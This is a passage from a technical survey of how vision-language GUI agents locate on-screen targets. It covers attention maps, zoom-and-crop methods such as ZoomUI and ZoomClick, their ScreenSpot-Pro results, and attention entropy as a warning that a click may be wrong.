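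The loss rewards attention on the target and also penalises it elsewhere, since the weights add up to one and any weight on the background raises the loss. They therefore aren't quite right to blame the first fault on the lack of a penalty. However, the loss doesn't depend on how the background weight is arranged. In map B from the earlier grid, the two cart patches had 0.30 each, the wish-list icon had 0.35, and the loss was 0.51. If the wish list's weight were spread thinly over all the other patches, the loss would still be 0.51, but the click would land on the cart.

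V2P, short for Valley-to-Peak, adds a term that tells these two maps apart:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}} = \sum_{i \in G} (a_k a_i)\, a_i$$

G is the set of patches that the box doesn't touch, and a_k is the weight of the target patch. The factor in brackets is how fast the target's weight falls as the score of patch i rises. In map B, the wish-list patch contributes 0.30 × 0.35 × 0.35, or about 0.037. The nine other background patches, whose weights total 0.05, together contribute less than 0.0001. The term therefore penalizes one background patch with a large weight far more than small weights spread over many patches.

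For the drift to the edges, V2P replaces the flat label with a bell curve around the element's centre and gives each patch the part of the curve that falls on it:

$$\sigma_x = \frac{\text{width}}{s}, \quad \sigma_y = \frac{\text{height}}{s}, \qquad y_i = \int_{R_i} \mathcal{N}(x, y;\, \mu, \Sigma)\, dx\, dy$$

R_i is the area of patch i, Σ contains the squares of the two standard deviations, and s controls the width of the curve. The idea comes from Fitts' law, a result about how people point at targets.

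The best setting on ScreenSpot-Pro was s = 1, which makes the standard deviation equal to the element's full width or height. Only about 15% of the curve then lies inside the box. For the cart icon, roughly a third of the label falls on the two patches the icon touches, and the rest falls on patches where the other loss term reduces attention, so the two terms conflict around small elements. The paper describes larger values of s as giving broader curves, but its formula makes them narrower. Accuracy fell at larger values, so it is unclear whether sharper or broader labels helped.

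V2P used the same training data as GUI-Actor, and its 7B model scored 52.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 44.6% for GUI-Actor. On ScreenSpot-v2, their scores were nearly the same, at 92.4% and 92.1%. Removing the bell-curve labels lowered V2P's ScreenSpot-Pro score to 47.5%, and removing the suppression term as well lowered it to 44.3%, so both parts contributed.

Chen and colleagues also examined 182 ScreenSpot-Pro targets that GUI-Actor missed and V2P hit. They attributed 92 of the misses to background distraction, 65 to confusion between centre and edge, and 25 to neither. V2P's net gain was about 125 targets, so if these 182 are all the targets it corrected, it must also have missed more than fifty that GUI-Actor hit, which the analysis doesn't cover.

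On ScreenSpot-Pro, accuracy rose by 6.3 points for both the smallest and the largest elements, although the paper stresses the gains on tiny targets. Even with sharper labels, V2P confuses elements that look alike, such as identical icons with different functions, where the model has to work out which one the user needs.

### Attention Cycle-Consistency: rebuilding the instruction

Kim and colleagues at Amazon raised a concern about shortcuts that applies to both GUI-AIMA and V2P, since both learn from boxes. The group's remedy, Attention Cycle-Consistency (ACC), is based on the idea that if attention follows the instruction, it should land on a region from which someone could work out the instruction.

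During training, ACC averages the patch vectors according to the attention map and passes the result to a small language model, GPT-2 medium, which tries to write the original instruction. ACC then computes a second map from the rebuilt instruction and compares it with the first. It adds three losses to the usual one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sem}} = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log P(t_l \mid t_{<l}, v_{\text{ctx}})$$

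$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{spa}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathrm{KL}(A\,\|\,\hat A) + \mathrm{KL}(\hat A\,\|\,A)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}} = |H(A) - 0.5|$$

The semantic loss is high when GPT-2 assigns low probability to the instruction's tokens t_1 to t_L, given the averaged patches v_ctx. The spatial loss is the divergence between the first map A and the second map Â, taken in both directions. The third loss pulls the map's entropy H, which measures how widely the weight is spread, towards 0.5. Kim and colleagues added it because a page may contain several similar buttons, and GPT-2 could rebuild the instruction from attention spread over all of them. They discard GPT-2 after training, so ACC adds no computation when the agent clicks.

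The entropy target is very low. Two equally bright patches have an entropy of 0.69, and fifty have 3.9. The main loss trains the model to spread attention across the whole of a large button, so the entropy loss works against it there. ACC did not get close to the target. Its average entropy on ScreenSpot-Pro fell from 4.22 to 3.46, which is equivalent to going from 68 equally bright patches to 32.

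Kim and colleagues tested ACC on two designs at two sizes, always with a second, zoomed look:

| Model | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Actor 2B | 86.24% → 86.71% | 44.59% → 44.78% | 52.48% → 54.43% |
| GUI-Actor 3B | 88.99% → 88.13% | 48.01% → 50.98% | 58.87% → 60.64% |
| GUI-AIMA 2B | 88.99% → 89.07% | 47.25% → 48.45% | 55.50% → 55.85% |
| GUI-AIMA 3B | 90.41% → 91.35% | 55.15% → 57.05% | 60.99% → 61.52% |

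Eleven of the twelve scores rose, but several of the changes are tiny. The first gain on ScreenSpot-Pro is three clicks, and the largest is 47. GUI-Actor 3B lost 11 clicks on ScreenSpot-v2 because it got worse at text, though slightly better at icons. The best ScreenSpot-Pro score, 57.05%, is below the 59.6% that Zhou and colleagues reported for GUI-AIMA with zooming but without ACC.

For GUI-Actor 3B, the semantic loss alone brought the ScreenSpot-Pro score to 50.16%, which is most of the improvement. The other two losses together added less than a point.

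### Whether rebuilding the instruction proves anything

Suppose a model has learned to click the top right corner whenever an instruction mentions shopping. On the toy shop page, its attention lands on the cart icon. GPT-2 generates "open the cart" from that region, and the rebuilt instruction sends attention back to the top right. Both consistency losses are low because the shortcut led to the right element. ACC can penalise attention on a region unrelated to the instruction, but it can't distinguish attention drawn by the icon's appearance from attention drawn by its position. A test like the earlier swap of icon and logo could, but Kim and colleagues didn't run one.

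Attention is also more spread out than the term "attended region" suggests. On ScreenSpot-Pro, ACC raised the share of attention inside the target's box from 12.8% to 17.3%, so more than four-fifths still fell elsewhere. The share inside the box is probably larger on the ordinary screens used in training, where targets are bigger. GPT-2 receives a single blend of all the patches, so clues from the rest of the page may help it guess the instruction.

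Networks trained with a reconstruction loss can satisfy it in ways nobody intended. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) describes a system that turned aerial photographs into street maps and back again. It restored a pattern of black dots on a white roof even though the roof was plain grey on the map. The network had encoded the details in a signal too faint for people to see, and compressing the map as a JPEG destroyed the reconstruction. An attention map over thousands of patches could hold a similar code in its low weights, though there is no evidence that ACC produces one. Kim and colleagues do prevent a different shortcut, in which GPT-2 writes the same text for every screen, by stopping the spatial loss from changing the reconstruction step.

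Better accuracy doesn't settle the matter either, as earlier work on answering questions about photographs illustrates. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, examined two methods, HINT and SCR, that train a model to rely on image regions people had marked as relevant. They repeated the training with irrelevant regions and with random ones:

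| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Marked by people | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |

The model without either method scored 40.1%. Since the choice of regions made no difference, Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the extra training had helped by weakening the model's tendency to guess common answers.

This objection does not apply to GUI-AIMA or V2P as ways of clicking, because the map determines where they click and random boxes would ruin it. It does apply to ACC, which uses its losses in addition to the boxes. A fair control would have GPT-2 rebuild an instruction taken from a different screenshot. If accuracy rose by the same amount, the improvement would not come from matching words to elements. Real instructions are also an imperfect standard, since *UI-Ins* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found flaws in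 23.3% of those in existing grounding datasets.

Training on random marks doesn't always work as well as training on human ones, as Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) found in *VisFIS* when they trained question-answering models with four objectives based on human marks. Three of the objectives would make good tests for a GUI agent. The model should still answer correctly when it sees only the important regions, become unsure when it sees only the unimportant ones, and give the same answer when the unimportant ones change. ACC resembles the first test, except that GPT-2, rather than the model that clicks, has to work from the region alone.

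Ying and colleagues also found that agreement between a model's explanation and people's marks was associated with better accuracy only when the explanation was faithful. Even models that did well on such tests generalised to unfamiliar data no better than their ordinary accuracy would predict. Passing all three tests would therefore still be weak evidence of how well an agent performs on new software.

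### A better pointer and a weaker witness

When an attention map peaks on the cart icon before the model has been trained on boxes, we learn a little about the model, because nobody trained that head to attend there. After that training, the peak is the intended result, so a high score shows that the training succeeded but is weak evidence of how the original model found its targets.

Trifuse's attention map, taken from Qwen2.5-VL-3B without further training, located 8.0% of the targets on ScreenSpot-Pro, while GUI-AIMA located 49.8% after training the same model. The two methods combine attention heads differently, so training may not account for the whole difference. Zhou and colleagues argue that light training brings out an ability the model already has, and the small amount of data they needed supports this. But they trained all the model's parameters on 259,000 labelled elements, which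 can teach it a good deal. Freezing the model and training only one weight per head would be a cleaner test, because the attention maps would still come from the original model.

Training can also hide a second valid target from the attention map. In the toy shop, an untrained head gave the icon a weight of 0.44 and the equally valid text link 0.40. If a training example marks only the icon, the loss pushes the link's weight towards zero, and V2P's suppression term is strongest when a competing element has a high weight. A single bright peak after such training doesn't show that the model considered only one element, because the loss may have removed the second peak.

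Attention may still affect a trained model's output. *Attention in Reasoning* (2022) replaced the attention of a model that answers questions about images. Correct attention raised accuracy by 8.00 points, and random attention lowered it by 7.39. The model still gave some right answers with wrong attention and some wrong answers with reasonable attention. GUI-AIMA ties attention more closely to the output, because it takes the click location from the attention map.

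An attention map doesn't explain why an agent clicks the wrong element. In Microsoft Word on a Mac, GUI-AIMA clicked "Select Picture" when it should first have clicked "Picture". The map correctly showed where the click went, but the mistake was in the order of the steps. All the boxes in GUI-AIMA's training marked where to click, without giving a reason for clicking there.

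## Zooming where attention points, and what it shows about missed clicks

Many wrong clicks land close to the target. A common remedy is to crop the screenshot around the likely place, enlarge the crop and run the model again on the enlarged crop. This raises accuracy a lot on large screens, and we can learn something about what caused the misses from which ones it corrects.

A screen of 3840 by 2160 pixels yields more than 10,000 patches of 28 by 28 pixels. Zhou and colleagues note that agents usually shrink such a screenshot before the model processes it, to save memory. Halving each side reduces the number of patches to about 2,600, but a cart icon 40 pixels wide is then 20 pixels wide, narrower than a patch. The patch's vector then represents the icon together with whatever else lies in that square. Li and colleagues give an input size of 448 by 448 pixels for QwenVL, an early open model.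 At that size, the same icon would be less than five pixels wide. They also tested four models on ScreenSpot-v2, and all four became less accurate as the targets got smaller.

Cropping helps because the crop comes from the original screenshot. If an agent cuts out a 960-by-540-pixel window around the icon and doubles its size, the icon becomes 80 pixels wide and covers about eight patches. The enlargement spreads the existing pixels over more patches, each with its own vector, but adds no detail.

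### Four ways to miss the cart

Suppose an agent should click the cart icon at the top right of the toy shop's page and misses.

In a near miss, the click lands a few pixels outside the icon. A crop around that click contains the icon, and a second attempt on the enlarged crop has a good chance of hitting it.

The agent may instead find the right region but click the wrong element, such as the wish-list icon next to the cart. Zooming in should make the two icons distinguishable if they looked alike only because the screenshot was too small. But if the model hasn't learned which symbol stands for the cart, it can make the same mistake at any size.

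When the click lands in the wrong region, such as the page's footer, a crop around it leaves out the icon, so looking again inside the crop can't find it. In an example from Li and colleagues, the instruction was "delete file or folder", and the model's first guess was so far off that on the second look it chose a file tab in a code editor in the background.

Finally, the model may name the right element but give the wrong coordinates for it, as with the "Notifications" entry described earlier. A crop around those coordinates misses the element here too, but if the model's attention was on the right entry, a crop around the attention would contain it. Cropping around attention should have its clearest advantage over cropping around the click in these cases.

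### ZoomUI, step by step

*Zoom to Essence* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents ZoomUI, which uses the attention of a general model, Qwen2.5-VL, to choose where to crop the screenshot. It leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

ZoomUI begins by turning the instruction into a description of what the target looks like, such as "a gray camera icon" for "take a screenshot". To improve the description, it adds six adjustable vectors v to the end of the prompt. The model writes a description of M tokens, and ZoomUI scores it by

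$$J(v) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{M} \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \text{screenshot}, \text{prompt}, v)$$

ZoomUI then adjusts the vectors to raise the score, which is the model's average confidence in the words it has written. It does this in five steps by default. The score can be high even when the model has described the wrong element.

Much of the choice of target can happen in this step. Given "clear the search", the model has to choose the small × beside the search bar instead of, say, a recycle bin. The model has therefore already described the target element before ZoomUI takes any attention map.

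Next, the model starts to write a box around the target in the form [x1, y1, x2, y2]. ZoomUI records attention at the opening bracket and the three commas, because each comes just before a number. It uses one layer, about 70% of the way through the model, and keeps each patch's highest weight from any head at any of the four tokens. In the 7B model, with 28 heads per layer, this combines 112 maps into one.

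A window of 784 by 784 pixels, or 28 by 28 patches, then slides over the combined map M. For each position (u, v), ZoomUI adds up the weights inside the window:

$$M_i = \max_{t,\,h} A_{h,t,i}, \qquad S(u,v) = \sum_{i=0}^{27}\sum_{j=0}^{27} M(u+i,\; v+j)$$

The window with the largest sum determines the centre of the crop. ZoomUI enlarges the crop, gives it to the model and repeats the process for up to three crops.

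A window's score is the sum of the weights inside it, so the highest-scoring window can leave out the brightest patch. Suppose four patches in a row on the toy shop's page have weights of 0.30 (the logo), 0.02 (a blank patch), 0.20 (the cart icon) and 0.20 (the cart link) in the combined map. A window two patches wide scores 0.32 over the logo and the blank patch, but 0.40 over the icon and the link. The crop therefore contains both valid targets, and neither needs a higher weight than the other.

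That makes choosing a crop much easier than placing a click. At full resolution on a 3840 by 2160 screen, the window covers about 7% of the area, roughly a hundred times the area of an average target in ScreenSpot-Pro, so the map can highlight the wrong element and still produce a useful crop.

### How much zooming contributed

Liu and colleagues removed parts of ZoomUI to see how much each one mattered on ScreenSpot-Pro:

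| Version | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model, written coordinates | 16.1% | 26.8% |
| Description, no zooming | 16.9% | 20.4% |
| Zooming, original instruction | 15.5% | 44.9% |
| Zooming, description without adjusted vectors | 39.9% | 46.5% |
| Full ZoomUI | 40.2% | 52.2% |

(Their main results list the full 7B version at 52.8%.)

Liu and colleagues conclude that seeing fine detail matters more than refining the instruction. The 7B results support this, since zooming alone raised accuracy by 18 points over the plain model, while the description alone lowered it by six. The 3B results don't support it, since zooming alone did not help and accuracy rose only when it was combined with the description. This may be because the 3B model's attention often went to the wrong region until the prompt included a description of the target. The adjusted vectors themselves added almost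 six points in the 7B model but only 0.3 points, or about five clicks, in the 3B model.

ZoomUI scores about the same as UI-Ins-7B, which reached 52.2% after training on 316,000 examples. However, ZoomUI needs up to three extra looks at the screen, as well as the steps that adjust its vectors. On MMBench-GUI, which has smaller screens and more explicit instructions, ZoomUI scored 72.8% and UI-Ins-7B 83.1%. This is consistent with ZoomUI mainly making up for lost detail and vague wording, which are less common in MMBench-GUI.

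### Attention between the digits

ZoomUI uses attention from when the model writes coordinates because Liu and colleagues argue that attention at that stage should be "the most faithful grounding of the target element's position". They tested this by using attention from earlier, while the model was still processing the prompt. Their results table lists 18.1 with a downward arrow for ScreenSpot-Pro, which could mean an accuracy of 18.1% or a drop of 18.1 points to 34.7%. Either would be far below the full method's 52.8%. In one of their examples, the earlier attention map led to a crop in the upper left corner of the screen, far from the target.

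This is good evidence that the later attention gives better crops in ZoomUI, but weaker evidence that the earlier attention lacks the location. ZoomUI takes the maximum over every head in a layer, so a single head that puts most of its weight on an attention sink can dominate the combined map. Methods that choose their heads more carefully, such as Kang and colleagues' localization heads and Trifuse, find targets in attention from the prompt. A fairer comparison would choose the best heads separately for each stage.

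Also, by the second comma, the model has already written x1 and y1, and its attention can follow those numbers. If x1 is wrong, the later maps may be bright over the part of the screen indicated by the coordinates already written, whether or not the target is there. The opening bracket comes before all the coordinates, so a map from that token alone would show more clearly where the model was attending before it wrote them.

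Liu and colleagues use "faithful" to mean accurate about position, which doesn't imply that the attention explains the click. Their experiments show that the attention is accurate enough to place a crop, but they don't establish whether the model used it to write its coordinates. The blocking experiments by Park and colleagues make it likely that some heads at this stage matter for placing a box. Either way, the description of the target came first, so these maps are evidence about grounding much more than about target choice.

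ZoomUI was more accurate when it used attention from 70% of the way through the model's layers than from early, middle or final layers. Liu and colleagues suggest that the early layers have not yet identified the target and that the final ones are mainly preparing the next token. A window of 512 pixels was no better than one of 784, and accuracy peaked at three crops. They compared these settings on the same four benchmarks they used to report results, so the reported scores are probably a little too high.

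### What a second look corrects

Zhou and colleagues analysed zooming in more detail with GUI-AIMA, which uses trained attention to choose where to click. The model predicts a point from the whole screenshot, crops a 448-pixel region around it, enlarges the crop and predicts again. Zooming requires no additional training.

The results below are for the version of GUI-AIMA released in November 2025, which scored 47.06% on ScreenSpot-Pro in a single pass. They shouldn't be combined with the higher scores of the revised model. A near miss is a click that would have counted as correct if the target's box had been up to five patches larger. Of the 1,581 targets, those with neither a correct click nor a near miss are counted as farther misses.

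| Second look | Near misses | Farther misses | Clicks corrected | Clicks spoiled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 306 | 531 | – | – | 47.06% |
| Crop only | 249 | 539 | 156 | 107 | 50.16% |
| Crop, enlarged 1.5 times | 159 | 518 | 208 | 48 | 57.18% |
| Crop, enlarged 2 times | 147 | 508 | 215 | 33 | 58.57% |
| Crop, enlarged 3 times | 152 | 508 | 219 | 42 | 58.25% |
| Crop, enlarged 4 times | 141 | 520 | 224 | 48 | 58.19% |

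With twofold enlargement, the second look corrected 215 missed clicks and turned 33 correct clicks into misses, a net gain of 182. This gain is 11.5% of the targets, which equals the rise in accuracy, so the 215 must include any corrected clicks that started far from the target.

Most of the gain came from near misses. Their number fell by 159, while the number of farther misses fell by only 23. Among the clicks that had missed by no more than one patch, the count went from 158 to 39. (If the later counts measure distance in patches of the enlarged crop, where each patch spans less of the screen, some of this fall comes from the change of unit.)

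Cropping without enlargement removes competing elements but adds no detail. It corrected 156 clicks, which suggests that competition from the rest of the screen caused some of the misses. But it also turned 107 correct clicks into misses, perhaps because the model lost context it was using. Enlarging the crop increased the number of corrections and cut the number of new misses by more than two-thirds, so for this model the small size of elements seems to have been a bigger problem than clutter.

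Results on OSWorld-G also support this. Zooming raised GUI-AIMA's score for fine-grained manipulation, where the exact position matters, from 32.9% to 45.4%. For recognising elements, the score rose only from 64.9% to 67.0%.

Still, some near misses in the table are clicks on the wrong element rather than on empty space beside the right one. In a dense toolbar, a click two patches to the side may hit a different tool. Zhou and colleagues show a case in which GUI-AIMA found the right group of tools but not the right icon. The distances they report can't distinguish a badly placed click meant for the right icon from a well-placed click on its neighbour. Telling them apart would require labelling every element on the screen and checking which one each click hit.

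The second look barely reduced the 531 farther misses, which is understandable because the crop was centred on a point in the wrong region. These misses make up nearly two-thirds of the total, so in most cases where GUI-AIMA missed, its attention map led to a point well away from the target.

### Cropping around the click

An agent doesn't need an attention map to choose a crop. It can write coordinates as usual and crop around them.

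Li and colleagues' ReGround zooms in only once, using a crop of a fixed size. It raised OS-Atlas-7B's accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 18.9% to 40.2%. Methods that narrowed the view three times did worse, scoring about 31% when they chose one quarter of the image at each step and 32% when they centred each crop on the latest prediction. The best crop size depended on the model. OS-Atlas-7B did best with crops of 1024 by 1024 pixels and dropped to 25.1% at 512 by 512, while UGround did best at 768 by 768.

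RegionFocus, the method in *Visual Test-time Scaling for GUI Agent Grounding* (Luo, Logeswaran and colleagues, 2025), zooms in only when a click seems wrong. It marks the proposed click with a pink star on the screenshot and prompts the model to judge whether the click is correct. If the model judges it incorrect, the model gives a point of interest, and RegionFocus crops a box around that point, half as wide and half as high as the screen. The model proposes new clicks from the crops, RegionFocus marks them on the screenshot, and the model picks one. On live websites, a click that changes nothing on the page can also trigger the zoom.

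Two of Luo and colleagues' side experiments, on a subset of live web tasks, fit what attention maps have suggested about written coordinates. When the model had to write the crop's borders, it completed 28.1% of the tasks, compared with 43.2% when it supplied only the central point. When RegionFocus listed earlier attempts as coordinates in text instead of marking them on the picture, the success rate fell from 43.2% to 37.2%. The model seems to have related a place to its surroundings better when it could see the place than when it had only the coordinates.

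Jiang and colleagues' method, ZoomClick, is designed to put the first crop in the right region. The model predicts one click from the whole screenshot and one from each quarter. If a quarter prediction is close enough to the whole-screen prediction, ZoomClick starts from the quarter prediction. Otherwise it starts from the whole-screen one. It then shrinks the view around the latest prediction, usually halving its width and height, until it reaches a set number of steps or a minimum size. Halving the view twice scored 63.9%, compared with 62.1% for cutting it to a quarter of the width and height in one step. The intermediate view gives the model a chance to correct its aim before the crop excludes too much.

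Checking the quarters first improved every model by 0.2 to 4.1 points, depending on the model and the number of steps. Asking a model to judge the starting point worked less well than measuring the distance between predictions. For Qwen3-VL-32B, accuracy after one crop was 61.9% with the judge and 71.3% with the distance rule.

The table shows ScreenSpot-Pro accuracy before and after zooming, with GUI-AIMA's attention-based clicks for comparison:

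| Method and model | All targets | Text | Icons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReGround, OS-Atlas-7B | 18.9% → 40.2% | 28.1% → 55.7% | 4.0% → 15.1% |
| RegionFocus, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 26.8% → 33.5% | 39.3% → 48.0% | 6.6% → 9.9% |
| RegionFocus, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.8% → 61.6% | 64.9% → 78.6% | 20.2% → 34.1% |
| GUI-AIMA-3B, November 2025 | 47.1% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 72.1% | 23.5% → 36.8% |
| ZoomClick, UI-Venus-7B | 50.3% → 65.7% | 66.3% → 81.6% | 24.5% → 39.9% |
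| ZoomClick, Qwen3-VL-32B | 54.0% → 72.1% | 72.6% → 86.5% | 24.0% → 48.8% |
| ZoomClick, UI-Venus-72B | 61.4% → 73.1% | 76.6% → 86.4% | 36.8% → 51.5% |

All of these models improved, whether their first click came from written digits or from attention. But they started at very different levels and used different numbers of looks, so we can learn little from the size of their gains about which way of choosing a crop is best.

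### Whether attention finds better crops

One could measure what attention adds by running the same model twice with the same number and size of crops, centred first on the attention map and then on the written click. Liu and colleagues' ablation doesn't measure this because it removes zooming entirely, but figures from Jiang and colleagues allow a close comparison.

Jiang and colleagues built GUIZoom-Bench by sorting ScreenSpot-Pro's targets into five categories based on how UI-Venus-72B performed as it zoomed in. They then reported other models' accuracy in each category on the first look and after one, two and three crops. These models include Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which ZoomUI also uses. The percentages imply that the categories contain 928, 42, 217, 37 and 357 targets. With those counts, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's overall accuracy is 26.8% on the first look, which matches its usual score, and 43.8% after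 three crops around its own predictions.

ZoomUI, with the original instruction and up to three crops guided by attention, scored 44.9%. The difference is about 18 clicks out of 1,581. The two teams may have used different prompts and crop sizes, and either could explain so small a gap. On this evidence, attention chose crops about as well as the model's own clicks did, and ZoomUI could have gotten most of its gain from zooming without using the model's attention. The further rise to about 52% came from describing the target's appearance, which a method that crops around the click could also do.

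This result is a little surprising, given how often attention has marked the right place when the written coordinates were wrong. If that were common here, attention-guided crops should have a clear lead, because they would find elements that the model named correctly but gave the wrong coordinates for. Perhaps such cases are rare for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on these screens. Or ZoomUI may find some of these elements but miss about as many others because its map highlights an attention sink or a similar-looking element. Comparing which targets each method hit would help distinguish these explanations.

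Screen shape could also matter. ScreenSpot-Pro consists of desktop screens, but TAG's largest gains over written coordinates came on tall screenshots. On those, the coordinates a model writes may be so far off that a crop around them misses the target, while the attention map still marks the right region.

The same figures suggest that RegionFocus loses something by waiting for the model to doubt itself. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B it reached only 33.5%, ten points less than simply cropping around every prediction. A weak model may often approve its own wrong clicks, which then never get a second look. Luo and colleagues' larger Qwen model gained 14 points, and they argue that models can judge a marked click more reliably than they can produce one. (The spread of the model's attention could serve as another signal for when to zoom.)

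### Misses that survive enlargement

GUIZoom-Bench also shows how UI-Venus-72B's clicks changed as it zoomed. Judging by the category sizes, the model hit 970 targets on the first look but missed 42 of those as the view narrowed. Of the 611 it missed at first, it later hit 217 and kept hitting them, and it hit another 37 but then missed them again. It never hit the remaining 357, nearly three-fifths of its initial misses, in any of the three crops.

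Jiang and colleagues attribute this last group to very subtle targets or vague instructions. But Qwen3-VL-32B hit 27.2% of these targets after a single crop. Both models had the same pixels available, so different training or a better first guess must have mattered for the ones it hit.

Jiang and colleagues describe clicks that start out correct but move to another element once zooming removes the surroundings. For example, the shop's page might have two identical "Remove" buttons, one under the lamp and one under a chair, when the instruction is to remove the lamp. On the full page, the picture above each button shows which is which. A tight crop may contain both buttons but neither picture.

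Models differ in how much context they need. Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy rose from 65.2% with no minimum crop size to 72.3% with a minimum of 1024 pixels. UI-Venus-7B was most accurate with a minimum of 384 pixels and fell to about 63% with the larger minimums. Jiang and colleagues suggest that general models rely more on the whole scene, while models trained on interfaces have learned to recognise icons in small windows.

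Icons remain much harder than text even after zooming. With ZoomClick, UI-Venus-72B found 86.4% of text targets but only 51.5% of icons. In ScreenSpot-Pro, a target counts as an icon only if it has no text label, so the model has to infer its meaning from the picture alone. Li and colleagues point out that professional programs are designed for users who already know the symbols, and that many of these symbols rarely appear in the web data used to train models. Zooming in on an unfamiliar symbol may therefore not be enough for the model to identify it.

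Zooming nevertheless doubled Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy on icons, from 24.0% to 48.8%, so a large share of its failures can't have come from not knowing what the symbols meant. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, can find many of the icons it still missed. Astra scores 92.7% overall and icons make up 37.4% of the benchmark, so it must find at least four-fifths of them.

Some errors have little to do with how clearly the element appears to the model. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples from Microsoft Word, GUI-AIMA ignored the open "Paragraph" window and clicked a button elsewhere that had the same function but wasn't clickable at that moment. The button matched the instruction and would have matched it just as well in a closer view. To avoid the mistake, the model needed to account for the open window, which a crop around the wrong button could easily have left out.

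## Spread of attention as a sign that a click may be wrong

If an agent could tell which of its clicks were likely to miss, it could zoom in, ask the user or stop only when necessary. The best-supported warning signals come from the click itself. Attention maps also seem to offer warnings with little extra computation, because one bright patch suggests confidence and several suggest doubt, but a map can spread or narrow for other reasons too.

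### Measuring the spread

The usual measure of dispersion is entropy. For a map whose weights a_1 to a_M add up to one, it is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} a_i \log a_i$$

Entropy is in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is 0 when one patch has all the weight and log M when all M patches share it equally. Two simpler measures are the peak weight (the largest single weight) and the gap between the two strongest regions.

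On the toy shop's page, the weights of 0.44, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.06 have an entropy of about 1.12 nats, a peak of 0.44 and a gap of 0.04. All three measures reflect how close the weights on the icon and the link are. Suppose another page has one large "Checkout" button covering four patches, each with a weight of 0.25. The entropy is log 4, or 1.39 nats, which is higher than for the toy shop although the target is unambiguous.

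Adding up the weights within each element before taking the entropy removes this fault. The table shows each measure by patch and then by element:

| Map | Entropy | Peak weight | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy shop, before the thought | 1.12 → 1.12 | 0.44 → 0.44 | 0.04 → 0.04 |
| Toy shop, after the thought names the icon | 0.53 → 0.53 | 0.85 → 0.85 | 0.75 → 0.75 |
| Large button only | 1.39 → 0 | 0.25 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
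| Large button (0.2 per patch) and a small link (0.2) | 1.61 → 0.50 | 0.2 → 0.8 | 0 → 0.6 |

The two entropies differ by an exact amount:

$$H_{\text{patches}} = H_{\text{elements}} + \sum_{e} P_e H_e$$

P_e is the total attention weight on element e, and H_e is the entropy of the weights within it. The last term grows with the size of the attended elements, which is unrelated to uncertainty about which one to click.

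Target size has a large effect on entropy on real screens. A map spread evenly over the target has an entropy of about 3.9 for a typical ScreenSpot target but only 0.69 for a typical ScreenSpot-Pro one. Agents miss small targets more often, so entropy computed over patches could make riskier clicks look safer.

Entropy divided by its maximum is still a poor sign of error, because it can be higher for a correct map over a large button than for a map split between two small icons. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026), a paper on aerial and satellite images, scores concentration as 1 − H/log N, where H is the map's entropy and N is the number of patches, and crops the image only if the score is high enough. On a screen of 2,600 patches, attention spread evenly over the correct 50-patch button would score 0.50, while attention split evenly between two one-patch icons would score 0.91.

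Calculating entropy by element requires each element's boundaries, which can come from a web page's code or an icon detector. It also requires a rule for the background, since a large empty panel can have more total attention weight than any button.

### Other causes of spread and focus

Even the entropy over elements can be high when the click is correct. The cart icon and the link both open the cart, so an entropy of 1.12 nats is no reason to stop. Such cases also distort the scoring of any warning signal, because a click that works can be marked wrong for landing outside the annotated box. In *Right Click, Wrong Box*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) checked what clicks do, partly by executing them in live web applications. They found that about a fifth to a third of the clicks outside the annotated box still had the intended result.

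Useful context also spreads attention, as in the earlier example of comparing prices in a basket. Averaging over heads spreads it too. If one head puts all its weight on the icon and another puts all its weight on a price, each has an entropy of 0, but their average has an entropy of 0.69. The entropy of an average map is never lower than the average entropy of the heads. *Entropy-Gradient Grounding* (2026) points out that getting a clear map usually takes hand-picked heads or layers, so the measured spread also depends on that choice.

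Entropy can also depend on the stage of the output. In the robot-control models studied in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), it rose steadily over a sequence of planned movements before levelling off. A fair comparison between clicks therefore has to use maps from the same token.

A map can also show attention concentrated on the wrong place. Liu and colleagues found that, before their model started writing coordinates, its attention consistently favoured the edges of the interface, especially the top left corner. They suggest this happens because the model processes visual tokens from the top left to the bottom right. An agent whose thought names the wish list by mistake may attend to the wish-list icon with almost no spread. If the right element is further down the page, attention can also concentrate on the best visible substitute. *Chart the Invisible* (2026) describes agents that click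 the wrong element in this situation when they should scroll.

Training can weaken the signal further. Attention Cycle-Consistency pulls every map towards the same low entropy, whether or not the click is right.

### How to score a warning

Researchers mostly judge these signals by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a signal indicates more confidence in a randomly chosen correct click than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

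Suppose three correct clicks have entropies of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.39, where the last is the click on the large button, and two wrong clicks have entropies of 0.6 and 1.1. The wrong click has the higher entropy in four of the six pairs of one correct and one wrong click, so the AUROC is 0.67. If the other four maps cover only one-patch elements, summing attention by element lowers the entropy of the button click to 0 and leaves the others unchanged, which raises the AUROC to 1.

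Selective accuracy is the share of correct clicks among those the agent still makes after declining the least confident ones. In the example, three of the agent's five clicks are correct. If it makes only the three clicks with the lowest entropy, two are correct when entropy is computed by patch, and all three are correct when it is computed by element. AUARC, the area under the accuracy–rejection curve, averages selective accuracy over all rates of declining. Its maximum depends on the agent's accuracy when it declines no clicks, so AUARC can be used to compare signals but not agents.

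### Tests of attention entropy

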